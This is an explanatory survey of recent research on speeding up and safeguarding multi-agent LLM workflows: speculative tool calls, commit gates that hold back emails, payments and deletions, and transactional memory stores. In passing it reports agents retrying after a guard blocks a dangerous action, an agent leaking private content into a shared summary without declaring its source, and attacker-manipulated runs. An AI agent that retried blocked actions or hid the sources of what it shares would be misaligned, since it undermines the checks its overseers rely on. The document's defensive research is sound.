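In chess, for example, the speculator guesses a player's move while the player is still thinking, and the opponent starts analyzing a reply. If the guess is wrong, the opponent discards the analysis and starts again from the real position.

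For a long run, the expected share of time saved is

h/(1 + h) × s/(1 + s),

where h is the chance that at least one guess is right and s is how many times faster the speculator is than the actor. (This is a simplified form of their formula, which assumes random delays and independent guesses.) If h is 0.5 and the speculator is four times as fast, the saving is 0.33 × 0.8, or about 27%.

The saving can never exceed 50%, even if every guess is instant and correct. A correct guess gives the next step a head start, but the system makes no new guess during that step. Each correct guess therefore takes up two steps, and each wrong guess takes up one. If a fraction h of guesses are correct, the system averages h correct guesses for every 1 + h steps, which is at most one for every two steps.

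The chess games used GPT-5 as both actor and speculator, with less reasoning for the speculator. The hit rates and measured savings in the table come from Ye and colleagues and are averages over five runs of 30 steps. The upper limit is the formula's value for a speculator that takes no time.

| Guesses per step | Hit rate | Upper limit on time saved | Measured time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 24% | 11.8% |
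| 2 | 41.3% | 29% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 35% | 19.5% |

The measured savings are about half the limit, partly because a correct guess saves little when the next position is easy to analyze. Extra guesses also helped less than the formula assumes. If all three guesses were independent and as accurate as the first, the hit rate would be 68%.

Guessing uses many extra tokens because the system runs analyses that it then throws away. With three different guesses and a hit rate of 54.7%, the paper's formula gives about 160% more tokens than normal play, even if the speculator takes no time to guess. In a further test, the system continued only with guesses that it rated more than 50% likely to be right. This used the fewest extra tokens and still saved more time than always making one or two guesses.

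In a simulated online shop, the speculator correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the calls needed to answer a customer's next message. In HotpotQA, where agents answer questions through a series of Wikipedia searches, it correctly predicted up to 46% of calls with three guesses. These two tests measured only how often predictions were correct, so the paper's figure of "up to 20%" for time saved comes from chess alone.

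The HotpotQA test counted a guess as correct only if the call and its wording matched exactly, so two searches for the same list of Nobel laureates counted as different if their words were in a different order. Stronger models often had lower hit rates because they phrased their searches in more varied ways. Strict matching wastes some useful work, but it avoids the mistake Sherlock could make with "passed" and "failed".

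### Looking further ahead

A newer paper, *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller savings from Speculative Actions. It replayed recorded runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the method saved almost nothing in most settings. In one comparison, the method cut the median run from 229 to 226 seconds.

The problem was that calls of at least one second made up 17% of all tool calls but 97% of the time spent on tools. Guessing a call in advance saves at most the time the model spends deciding what to do, which is a small fraction of a long software build or training run.

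Guessing several steps ahead would start calls earlier and raise the theoretical limit on time saved from 50% to 100%. But every guess in the chain has to be right, and on Terminal-Bench the share of correct chains fell from 20.9% for one step to 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five. AOSpec instead predicts a slow call without predicting the steps before it, and runs the call in a private copy of the environment. It also predicts the output of calls that are still running, so the model can continue. Together these methods saved 11.8% to 32.5% of the time on average, depending on how fast the model generated text. These results come from replayed runs, where an early call could not change the agent's later steps.

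Some tasks don't require a fast model's guess to match a slower model's choice. Ye and colleagues had a fast model adjust a Linux scheduler setting every second, while a slower model replaced the fast model's choice every 10 to 15 seconds. After a deliberately bad setting, the 95th-percentile delay averaged 38 milliseconds with both models and 54 with the slower one alone. The fast model's guesses took effect on the live system without any check, which was reasonable because a poor setting slowed the system only a little and the next write replaced it.

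### A rule for when to run ahead

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, proposes a rule that compares the time a guess may save with the money it may waste. The expected value of running ahead is

EV = h × V − (1 − h) × C,

where h is again the chance that the guess is useful, V is the value of the time saved and C is the cost of the early call. C counts only when the guess fails, because the system would have had to pay for a successful call anyway. The system runs ahead if

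EV ≥ (1 − α) × C.

The operator sets α between 0, when cost matters most, and 1, when speed matters most.

In Fareed's example, one agent extracts a list of topics from a document and another researches a topic. The research call costs 1.65 cents. Starting it early saves five seconds, which the operator values at one cent each, so V is 5 cents. With α at 0.5, EV must be at least 0.825 cents.

Three of four earlier guesses were useful. Fareed combines this record with a starting estimate of 70%, weighted as two observations, so h, the estimated chance that a guess is useful, is (1.4 + 3)/(2 + 4), or about 0.73. The expected value (EV) of starting the research early is then 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 1.65, or about 3.2 cents, so it should start early.

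If h is only 0.3, the agent should wait. EV is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1.65, or about 0.35 cents, so running ahead would still gain a little on average, but not enough to meet the threshold. If the operator had set α to 1, the agent would run ahead.

At these prices, the break-even chance of success is 37% with α at 0.5, and 25% even with α at 1. If we use Sherlock's match rate for h, the rule would favor running ahead of most of Sherlock's verifiers, but never ahead of those with match rates of 0.10 to 0.13 on tool tasks.

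Fareed specified this rule in detail but didn't test it on working agents. The paper's experiments are simulations that check the rule against its own equations, without any model calls. One of them wrongly gives a break-even point of 0.19 where the rule's definition gives 0.26. A system using the lower figure would run ahead on a guess with a 20% chance of success, which another table in the paper correctly marks as one to wait for. Fareed recommends starting with old logs, then running speculative calls in the background without using their results, before relying on the rule.

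The rule is narrower than the general waiting rule because C covers only the price of the call. Fareed therefore allows a speculative call only if it has no outside effects, if repeating it leaves the same final state, or if the system can hold back its effects until the guess is confirmed. B could draft its report early under this rule, but it could not immediately delete the orders table, however high the expected value.

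Fareed also acknowledges that early calls may slow down other agents' work when agents share limited computing capacity. The formula ignores this slowdown because the price of the call doesn't include it.

### When another agent has read the provisional result

These systems can discard a failed guess cleanly because they mostly control a single workflow. Sherlock tracks which steps received a given output, so it can find everything that needs to be redone. Other designs keep speculative work in private copies of the files. *TomasuLLM* (2026) blocks outgoing network messages and discards the entire copy if a check fails. *B-PASTE* (2026) keeps each branch's writes private until it accepts that branch.

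B could use a private copy to draft its report while a verifier checks A's record. B could also delete the orders table in the private copy and test the steps that follow. But only deleting the real table would free storage, so B would gain little from deleting the copied table early.

Keeping provisional results private also forces other agents to wait or do the same work themselves. If the shared store lets other agents read those results, a rollback has to find everything the agents built on them. Sherlock's map of its workflow won't include an agent that happened to read an entry in a shared log. The store would have to record which agents read which entries, as in Khan's experiments with retracted plans, and then identify which derived records to repair.

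Expected waste also grows when more agents read the same unconfirmed output. In the Sherlock example with a match rate of 0.8, the workflow's own early steps put 6 cents at risk, for an expected waste of 1.2 cents. If four other agents each do another 6 cents' worth of work based on that output, the expected waste rises to 6 cents. Those agents will also keep working after the verifier's delay ends unless the store stops them. If they publish provisional results, the uncertainty compounds. With independent checks and a match rate of 0.8 for each, a chain of three records remains unchanged only about half the time.

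Sherlock found that the number of steps that used an output had little effect on how much harm an error in it did, but this may not apply to shared state. Ro and colleagues measured harm to one final answer, which later steps could still correct. When several agents read the same false record and each takes a separate action, the losses can add up, so it is probably worth running a verifier sooner on a widely read record.

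A correct guess can also become outdated. Speculative Actions identifies an early call by its name and parameters. Suppose the online shop's system looks up an order in advance and another agent then changes it. When the customer asks about the order, the new call matches the early one, but the stored answer is stale. Ye and colleagues describe their method as "lossless", meaning that the outcome is the same as without speculation, but this holds only if nobody else changes the data in the meantime.

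AOSpec comes closest to solving this problem. It keeps an early result only if the command matches and the files haven't changed since the command started. This resembles validation under optimistic control, with the entire file system as the read set. If several agents shared those files, any commit that changed them would therefore invalidate all the early results. The check also covers only files, so it would miss a change in an outside service.

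*VST* (2026) speculates across two agents whose work affects each other. It predicts how their guidance will develop over several rounds, runs both agents on that prediction and checks the quality of the results. If the results fail, it restores an exact earlier state. This works because a single system controls both agents. Accepted results only have to pass this check, so they may differ from what the agents would have produced without speculation.

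Restoring the shared state doesn't change what an agent remembers. *Quine* (2026), a paper on running agents as operating-system processes, distinguishes an agent's beliefs and plans from its effects on files and other resources, and argues that agents need to undo those effects without losing what they learned from a failed attempt. Keeping what it learned helps an agent avoid repeating its own mistakes. But an agent that read another agent's provisional record still has the text in its context after the rollback, so the system has to notify every agent that read the record that it was withdrawn, even those that haven't written anything yet.

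## Experiments on holding back actions that cannot be undone

Several research groups have tested gates that hold back emails, payments and permanent deletions, which rolling back the shared state can't undo. CoAgent's rule for unrecoverable tools is a simple gate, and MemTX has one inside the memory system. The gates differ mainly in what they check before allowing an action.

### How Atomix holds back an email

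*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight reservation fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email.

Atomix sits between the agents and their tools. Each tool has an *adapter*, a short piece of code that specifies which records the tool accesses and what type of effect it has.

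| Type of effect | Example | When the tool runs | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Immediately | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Bufferable | Write to a local file | At the commit | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | Email | At the commit | Atomix discards the email |

The agent gets a real confirmation number for the hotel but only a notice that the email is queued. This works if the rest of the task doesn't depend on the email's result. An agent that needs the recipient's answer before its next step would have to split the task in two.

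Atomix releases the email in five steps:

1. Once all the tool calls in a transaction have returned, the software that runs the agents *seals* it. Any further read or effect makes Atomix abort the transaction.
2. Atomix waits for earlier transactions on the same records. Each transaction has a number e, and each record r has a marker called frontier(r). The software raises the marker to e only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has finished. The transaction can commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e for every record r that it read or changed.
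3. Atomix checks whether anything the transaction read has changed since. If so, it aborts the transaction and retries it.
4. A check written by the developer, called a pre-commit hook, can veto the transaction.
5. Atomix sends the email.

Suppose transaction 7 has read order 12 while transaction 5 is still working on it. Transaction 7's email waits. If transaction 5 commits a change to the order, transaction 7 fails step 3 and starts again. A transaction that touches only order 13 doesn't wait for either.

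### Five ways for a task to fail

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether tasks that later aborted still sent emails. They caused the aborts in five ways, with 100 trials each: a tool failed, a parallel plan won, something the agent had read changed, the task failed the pre-commit check, or time ran out. A real mail and web endpoint recorded every message that got through.

| Method | Emails that escaped, out of 500 | Causes of abort that led to leaks |
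|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | All five |
| Compensation | 400 | All except the veto |
| Restoring a saved state and replaying | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | None |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 | None |
| Atomix | 0 | None |
| Atomix with the email mislabeled | 300 | Losing plan, changed read, timeout |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that were supposed to go out, so none of them reached zero by blocking everything.

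Compensation leaked emails because it acts only after they are sent. Replay restores the agent's memory and repeats the call, which sends the email again without recalling the first one. For each cause of abort, a method leaked either in all 100 trials or in none. The repetitions therefore add little evidence, and the percentages don't predict how often emails would escape in a deployed system.

Replay looks much better, and about as good as Atomix, if we count only completed tasks. In a simulated online shop where 30% of tool calls failed, agents finished 57% of tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% with replay, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the other methods, they finished 0% to 7%.

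Two older methods matched Atomix at zero leaks. Try-confirm-cancel splits each tool's work into a provisional step and a later confirmation or cancellation. The other combines locks, a log of intended changes and rollback. Both held the email back because the researchers had written code to do so, about 50 lines per tool for the first method and 30 for the second. An Atomix adapter took about 17. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, both older methods leak emails from losing plans without the extra code, but their table shows this only for try-confirm-cancel. They also built all the alternatives to Atomix themselves, so the fairest conclusion is that any of the three methods can hold back an email and that Atomix needs the least code per tool.

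### Wrong labels and false records

Atomix relies on the adapter's description of an action. When the researchers labeled the email as something other than irreversible, Atomix sent it immediately, and 300 of the 500 emails went out when they should not have. In a separate test, the researchers introduced other errors into the adapters and ran 200 trials for each.

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
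|---|---|
| Wrong type of effect | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
| No compensating action | 35 irreversible effects leaked |
| Too few records listed | 66 broken invariants |
| Too many records listed | No leaks or broken invariants, but less parallel work |

Only the last error is safe, so a developer who is unsure which records a tool touches should list more of them.

Correct labels don't help if the agent acts on false information. Atomix committed all 22 attempted actions that were wrong in substance, but none after the researchers added a pre-commit check that could recognize these errors. Without such a check, B's deletion of the orders table would pass the first four steps, because A's false record is committed and nobody has changed it.

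The delay was small in these tests. With four agents and a real model call between reading and writing, Atomix added 635 milliseconds of waiting per run, compared with 1,651 for a lock on the whole workflow. However, an agent that hangs can hold up other agents' emails until its time limit expires. Also, when a task has two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release them one after the other. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, nothing can restore the original state.

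### Judging the whole task before release

Sometimes each step of a task is acceptable but the combination isn't. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password for software), summarizes them and posts the summary to a Slack channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, but the summary may reveal the key.

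Cordon runs changes to local files in a private copy and puts outgoing messages in an *outbox*. It also records provenance, meaning which earlier results each step used. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks the file changes, the waiting messages and their provenance together. It then releases everything, discards everything or sends a particular action to a person for approval. In the outage example, the provenance links the Slack message to the log that contains the key, even if the key's exact text no longer appears in the message.

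The researchers built 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defense with five types of risk. In one, a cleanup command stayed inside a permitted folder but would have deleted many files. In another, a routine-looking helper command also changed remote login settings.

| Protection | Stopped in time | Noticed afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Imitations of existing defenses | 14 | 5 | 26 |
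| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

This perfect score calls for some caution because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that Cordon's rules cover. All 45 workflows were risky, so they can't be used to measure how often Cordon stops harmless work. On ordinary tasks, success rose from 87.5% to 90% on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and stayed at 100% on a subset of Terminal-Bench. The paper gives only success rates for these tasks, not the number of approvals they required.

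For the 45 risky workflows, it does report approvals and delay.

| Response to approval requests | Approvals | Average time per task | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 0 | 25.6 s | 1.89 million |
| Approve all | 45 | 31.4 s | 1.36 million |
| Reject risky actions | 36 | 23.6 s | 1.42 million |
| Mixed | 40 | 31.1 s | 1.45 million |

Rejecting risky actions saved time because the agent stopped working on them. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, runs with Cordon were 25% to 28% shorter than unprotected runs. This implies that each task spent about 12 to 13 seconds waiting when the reviewer approved everything. A reviewer who took an hour to answer would add an hour to the task. One request per task is also enough to tempt a busy reviewer to approve without reading.

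Cordon also recovers well from failures that stay within its private copy. In 15 trials, it undid the failed step in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. Git's reset command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the agent could never continue. Adding a cleanup command removed those differences, but the agent could continue in only 12 trials because Git didn't restore some file permissions.

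Provenance would show that B's deletion depends on A's record. But Cordon cannot detect that the record is false, so someone would have to write a rule requiring independent evidence of a copy before a table is deleted.

### Why checking everything still left harm

AMV-Guard, the gate built by Wang and colleagues, does estimate whether a record is true. It applies the logic of their Proposition 1.

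The researchers tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with contacts, messages and device settings. An agent first collected facts in one session. The researchers then either changed some of those facts without telling it or left them all unchanged, and let it propose an action from memory. They saved 3,520 such cases and used 640 for the final test, repeating it three times with different check results. In 40 of the 640, the agent had chosen the wrong action for other reasons, so the figures for harm and allowed actions cover the remaining 600.

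| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average checking cost | Task success | Cases with an allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% | 100% |
| Check everything, then decide | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Static gate | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% | 38.8% |
| Adaptive gate (AMV-Guard) | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 44.2% |

The static gate had the same information as AMV-Guard but chose its checks in advance, while AMV-Guard reconsidered after each result. Adapting in this way reduced the resources used for checking by a third.

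The policy of checking everything did not prevent all harm, because some checks were wrong. The researchers had made some of them only 70% or 90% reliable, and in some cases two checks contradicted each other. The policy ran every available check within its budget and declined to act only if a fact remained unknown or uncheckable, without comparing the remaining doubt with the possible loss.

The adaptive gate prevented fewer useful actions than readers might infer from the 44.2% figure. A third of the proposed actions were safe, and the gate allowed all of them. In a further 11% of cases, it approved a new action after the agent replanned. In 31.8%, the task ended after the gate's feedback without an approved action, for example because the agent found that the work was already done. In the remaining 24%, the agent neither acted nor resolved the task. Two-thirds of the proposed actions were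 deliberately harmful test cases, so a gate in ordinary use should refuse a much smaller share.

The zero harm rate also excludes the agent's own planning mistakes. With those included, harm occurred in 7% of cases, because the gate checks facts and not whether the user wanted the action. In another test, the researchers kept the action and evidence fixed and changed only the possible loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It let no harmful actions through at the highest level, but it did in 64.2% of cases at the medium level, where it had calculated that the possible loss didn't justify most checks. Operators who set the loss too low for an action they care about could therefore get the same result.

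The gate needed to look two checks ahead because a single confirmation often wasn't enough to justify acting. In one development test, it allowed 100% of safe actions with this ability and only 17% without it.

### A less favorable result in AppWorld

Wang and colleagues then tested the decision rule in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people. They ran 100 tasks twice, once with correct memories and once with outdated ones. Each action had a single combined check, so the experiment tested only part of AMV-Guard.

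| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Safe actions allowed | Average checking cost | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 18.9% | 100% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Check everything, then decide | 6.3% | 54.7% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| Static gate | 8.4% | 72.6% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
| Adaptive gate | 7.9% | 70.5% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

The adaptive gate refused about 30% of safe actions and still let some harmful ones through. It prevented harm in only one more case out of 190 than the static gate, so we can't conclude that it was safer.

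Compared with always acting, the adaptive gate prevented about 21 harmful actions but completed 15 fewer tasks. That is worthwhile if a harmful action is clearly worse than an unfinished task, as with a payment to the wrong person, but not if the user can fix the mistake in a minute.

### Does the change matter?

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. A version check blocks the write after any change to the record, while a *predicate check* tests whether the conditions that make the action safe still hold. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, including deleting files, granting access and restarting jobs.

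In the main example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to make that snapshot the official version. Another process then makes one of three changes. The table also includes a stricter guard that blocks the action after any change in the system.

| Change before the agent's write | Any-change check | Version check | Predicate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
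| An audit updates the snapshot's record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

In 1,600 trials with a harmless change, the any-change check blocked 100% of safe actions, the version check 80% and the predicate check none. No check let an unsafe write through under the conditions the researchers specified. The version check's rate depends on the design of the test, because that check blocks whenever the record has changed, and 80% of the harmless changes altered the record.

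A second test had 16 other processes changing records at random while agents paused for 0.3 seconds before each write. When 10% of these processes made harmless changes, the version check wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts. At 70%, it wrongly blocked 45.5%, and 33.5% of attempts completed safely, compared with 77.8% under the predicate check and 3.5% under the any-change check. A version check would therefore stop a lot of good work on records that other agents constantly update for unrelated reasons.

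Unsafe writes also followed from 4.9% of decisions when the model had to state which version it had read. One model, Phi-4-mini, misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed. This never happened when the software recorded the version itself during the read.

Zheng and colleagues also studied what agents do after a guard blocks a dangerous action. Agents tried again in 48.2% of cases when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy. They did so in 26.6% of cases when the message included the current state, in 5.2% when it also reported that a safety condition had failed, and in 1.6% when it named the condition. Clear messages reduce the number of repeat attempts, but the guard still has to block those that remain.

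### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A predicate check protects only against dangers someone has listed. When Zheng and colleagues removed the condition on permissions, 8.0% of decisions became unsafe writes. The figure was 6.4% when they removed the condition on the record's status, and 4.0% when they removed the test for whether the action had already happened. Removing the condition on data integrity changed nothing, because another condition covered the same cases.

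They then tried five dangers that the conditions had never mentioned:

- Another job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- An approval expires before the agent grants access.
- Another process makes a newer snapshot official.
- Another process starts replacing the same password.
- The pool of available workers runs out before the agent adds more.

The predicate check let all five through in every trial. The version check caught the three that changed the agent's target record but missed the other two, the new use of the file and the shortage of workers, which appeared in other tables.

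Adding the missing condition may not be enough. For the file deletion, the researchers added a test for other jobs that use the file. The test worked if the other job had already committed, but failed in all 100 trials where the job and the deletion overlapped. The deletion became safe only when both agents had to lock the file's record first. Locking raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, a trivial delay for an action that cannot be undone.

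Permissions held in another system cause a similar problem. When someone revoked a permission after that system approved the action but before the write, the write still went through. This made 9.1% of decisions in the scripted test unsafe.

The choice between the two guards depends on the possible loss. Suppose a record has changed but all the written conditions still hold, and let *g* be the chance that the change is dangerous in a way nobody listed. Acting then costs gθ on average and blocking costs κ, so blocking is better when

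g > κ/θ.

With κ at 10 as before, an action with θ at 50 should go ahead unless *g* is above 20%. For the orders table, with θ at 10,000, the limit is 0.1%. A predicate check alone therefore suits frequent, low-risk actions. Before a deletion, it is safer to add a version check and make the agent read the record again after any change, even though most changes will be harmless. Neither check would catch a record that was false from the start.

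### Who decides that an action can be undone?

For all these gates, someone must decide which actions deserve special care. Researchers disagree even about how to classify email. Mohammadi and colleagues treat it as irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put any intended delivery to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

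Which side is right depends largely on what the email contains. A correction works well for a wrong figure in B's sales report, but it can't undo the disclosure of an API key. A single label for the email tool will therefore be too strict for some messages or too lax for others.

A wrong label matters just as much when an agent tries to undo its work. Zhai and colleagues built a method for handling users who change their instructions partway through a task. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns to the point just before that action. This wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than starting over. But the method checks only actions labeled compensable or irreversible, so it would skip a sent email mislabeled as reversible.

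Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, from R0 for reading to R4 for the least recoverable actions. For an action to count as fully restorable, it must meet three requirements:

1. The system has saved the complete earlier state.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, can restore that state without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

The researchers applied the classes to 536 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Many tools come with hints from their developers, such as whether the tool only reads data. The researchers could convert these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from their own labels. Under a rule that required approval from R2 upward, using the hints would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the researchers' labels required, and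 would have required approval for 41 tools that didn't need it under those labels.

The researchers' labels aren't a reliable standard either. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them and agreed with only 75, usually choosing a more severe class for the rest. The reviewer made 139 of these 148 ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. We therefore can't use the 118 differences to determine how many of the developers' hints were wrong.

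A tool's correct class can also change during a session. Once the agent has read anything, Waghmare and Sufi's gate reclassifies any tool that can send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which an attacker had manipulated the agent. The gate would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 cases they could trace, compared with 18 for a rule that separated only reading from writing. All 11 additional cases depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, each rule would have required about 1.6 approvals per run.

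After an agent acts, other agents can make the action harder to undo. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed it, and the researchers restored the version from before the agent's edit, which erased the colleague's work too. A method that merged the versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs and asked for help when they overlapped. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone else had since added. So an action that an agent working alone could safely undo may be irreversible in shared state, and the tool's developer can't know this in advance.

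The people who run the system are better placed to decide about important actions because they know about its backups, permissions and other users. Waghmare and Sufi let them lower a tool's class if the system saves the existing state before each call and confirms the save. If the save fails, the original class applies. The exception does not cover payments or disclosures.

A's record looks like that kind of confirmation for the orders table, but it may be false, so the gate would have to make its own backup and test restoring the orders from it. The backup would take up some of the storage that B wanted to free, but it could go on cheaper storage, and the operators could delete it once they had checked A's copy.

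## Memory experiments: unconfirmed, contradictory and withdrawn records

A gate acts when an agent is about to call a tool. A memory store can act earlier, by controlling which records agents read, which of two contradictory records counts as current, and what happens to everything based on a withdrawn record. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a store that does all three. They argue that recording an observation and deciding to believe it are separate steps, which most memory systems merge by treating every accepted record as true.

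### How a record matures in MemTX

Each MemTX record gives a value for one attribute of one thing. For example, Agent A's record could give the status of the orders copy as "complete and checked". Each record also includes the writer's confidence, the authority of its source, the period for which it is valid, the agents that may read it, and links to the records it is based on.

An agent first stages a record as a draft, which MemTX labels *tentative*. At the commit, the record has to pass four checks:

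1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9, as users and trusted tools do.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the record's period of validity.
3. **Conflict.** MemTX looks for other values of the same attribute. If they apply to different periods, both stay. If a rival record committed after this transaction began, MemTX rejects the new one as a late write, whatever its authority. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a user. This check also rejects records based on a revoked record, and those that would publish private content more widely.
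4. **Dependencies.** None of the records behind this one, directly or indirectly, may have a revocation pending.

A record that passes becomes *committed*. It reaches the highest state, *action-safe*, only if the application has declared that the transaction will have effects outside the system. MemTX can also quarantine a record that fails a check, mark it as superseded by a newer value, or revoke it permanently.

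If A is at least 60% confident and nobody has written a conflicting record, the record "complete and checked" passes all four checks even when the copy is faulty, because MemTX does not inspect the copy. "Action-safe" therefore means only that a record has passed these checks. The confidence threshold adds little, since models' raw confidence was unreliable in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### The gate and the repair

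MemTX refuses an agent's call to a tool marked irreversible if any agent, including the caller, has a tentative record in progress that is not part of the caller's snapshot. If the application has declared outside effects, MemTX also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe record.

The first rule would have made B wait while A's record was a draft. But drafts on unrelated subjects would also make B wait, so in a store where some agent is always drafting, B might never get to act. The main tests had at most three agents and four turns, which is too few to show whether this happens. The second rule is too permissive because any action-safe record satisfies it, so a confirmed note about office hours would be enough to allow deleting the orders table.

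When someone revokes a committed record, or a transaction aborts, MemTX follows the links to everything based on it.

| What was based on the record | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it |
| A summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until an agent rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
| A reversible tool action | Logs that someone must compensate for it |
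| An irreversible tool action | Logs it as a leaked effect |

If A's record turned out to be false after B had deleted the orders, MemTX would withdraw B's conclusions and log the deletion as a leak, but it wouldn't restore the orders. Even for reversible actions, it only logs that they need to be undone.

Li and colleagues had a program explore 5.5 million states of a small version of MemTX, with four records and three simultaneous transactions. It found no state that broke the gate's rules or left a derived record active after a withdrawal. This kind of testing had earlier exposed a defect in which an aborted transaction left some derived records in place. The guarantee covers only links that agents recorded.

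### Ninety cases and five models

No existing benchmark combined simultaneous writers with withdrawals, so Li and colleagues wrote their own. It has 90 cases covering six kinds of failure: false tool results, late writes, reads of drafts, contradictions, leaks of private content, and withdrawals that must reach derived records. Each kind has ten traps and five controls. The controls require a legitimate action, so a system that blocks everything fails them.

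The researchers compared MemTX with eight alternatives. Five were their own versions of published designs, including Cordon and Khan's verified system. The other three each added one MemTX feature to one of those designs. The strongest was Cordon with cascading revocation.

| Model | MemTX | Cordon with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% |
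| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% |

On GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, MemTX had its lowest score and finished two cases behind, a statistical tie. A stronger model therefore made up for the missing safeguards, at least in accuracy.

It did not make up for them in a second test, which replayed each system's committed records in 24 refund tasks. With GPT-5.5, MemTX completed all 24 without a harmful action. The Cordon version completed half and took a harmful action in a quarter. On 56 harder cases, most of which combined several failures, MemTX also led with GPT-5.5, by 92.9% to 76.8%.

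TOKI, another of the alternatives, resolves contradictions between records when agents write them. Depending on the model, it rejected or replaced 89% to 99% of the values that should not have survived, compared with 92% to 100% for MemTX. But agents using TOKI took harmful actions in 25% to 50% of the refund tasks, while those using MemTX took none with any model. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to TOKI having no drafts, gate or repair.

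The researchers built this test around the failures MemTX addresses and reimplemented most of the rival systems themselves, so the ranking is less informative than the effects of removing parts of MemTX. On the 90 cases, removing the comparison of contradictory values, the rule about private content or the cascading withdrawal lowered the score by about eleven points each. In a scripted version without a model, removing the evidence, validity or dependency check did not change the success rate. Revoking every derived item in the same way also worked as well as treating each type differently, although it lost the log of leaked actions.

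### How long should a reader wait?

Li and colleagues also ran the 90 scripted cases with different rules about which records an agent could read. The success rate was 0.689 when agents could read drafts and 0.800 when they could read only committed records. Every stricter rule also gave 0.800.

The difference is ten cases, the same as the number of traps about reading drafts. The other traps probably don't depend on the reading level.

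Waiting for the highest state can also make an agent fail its task. In another test with live models, the researchers declared every transaction to have outside effects, which hid all records that were not action-safe. When the initial records had not yet matured, each model lost between 13 and 17 of the 56 harder cases. Once those records had matured, the four stronger models stayed within one case of their normal results. The main runs with models used only the first of the gate's two rules, so they don't measure the protection the second adds.

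### Undeclared sources and successful retries

MemTX depends on agents to declare their sources. In one group of the harder cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. All nine systems failed all of these cases with every model. MemTX blocks such a summary if the agent declares the private record as its source, but GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring anything. The repair would also fail if B noted elsewhere that "the orders are safely stored" without linking the note to A's record, because the note would remain after A withdrew the record.

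A rejected write can also succeed on a second attempt. Suppose A has more authority than a monitoring agent.

| Step | Agent A | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a transaction | |
| 2 | | Commits "copy incomplete" |
| 3 | Tries to commit "copy complete", and MemTX rejects it as late | |
| 4 | Starts a new transaction, whose snapshot includes the monitoring agent's record | |
| 5 | Commits "copy complete", which now wins on authority | |

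A learns nothing new between steps 3 and 5, but its claim no longer counts as late. With three of the five models, retries like this got the stale value accepted under every system tested. A store could prevent this by treating a repeated claim as late until its writer cites evidence newer than the rival record.

MemTX also failed when an agent acted on a false tool result before committing anything for the gate to inspect. That accounted for four of its six failures in the scripted version of the harder cases.

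### Choosing between contradictory claims

Li and colleagues report that when two claims conflict, existing memory systems usually keep the last one written or ask a model to merge them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, propose keeping both claims and recording which one is currently trusted. Each item in LatticeMind is marked as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded.

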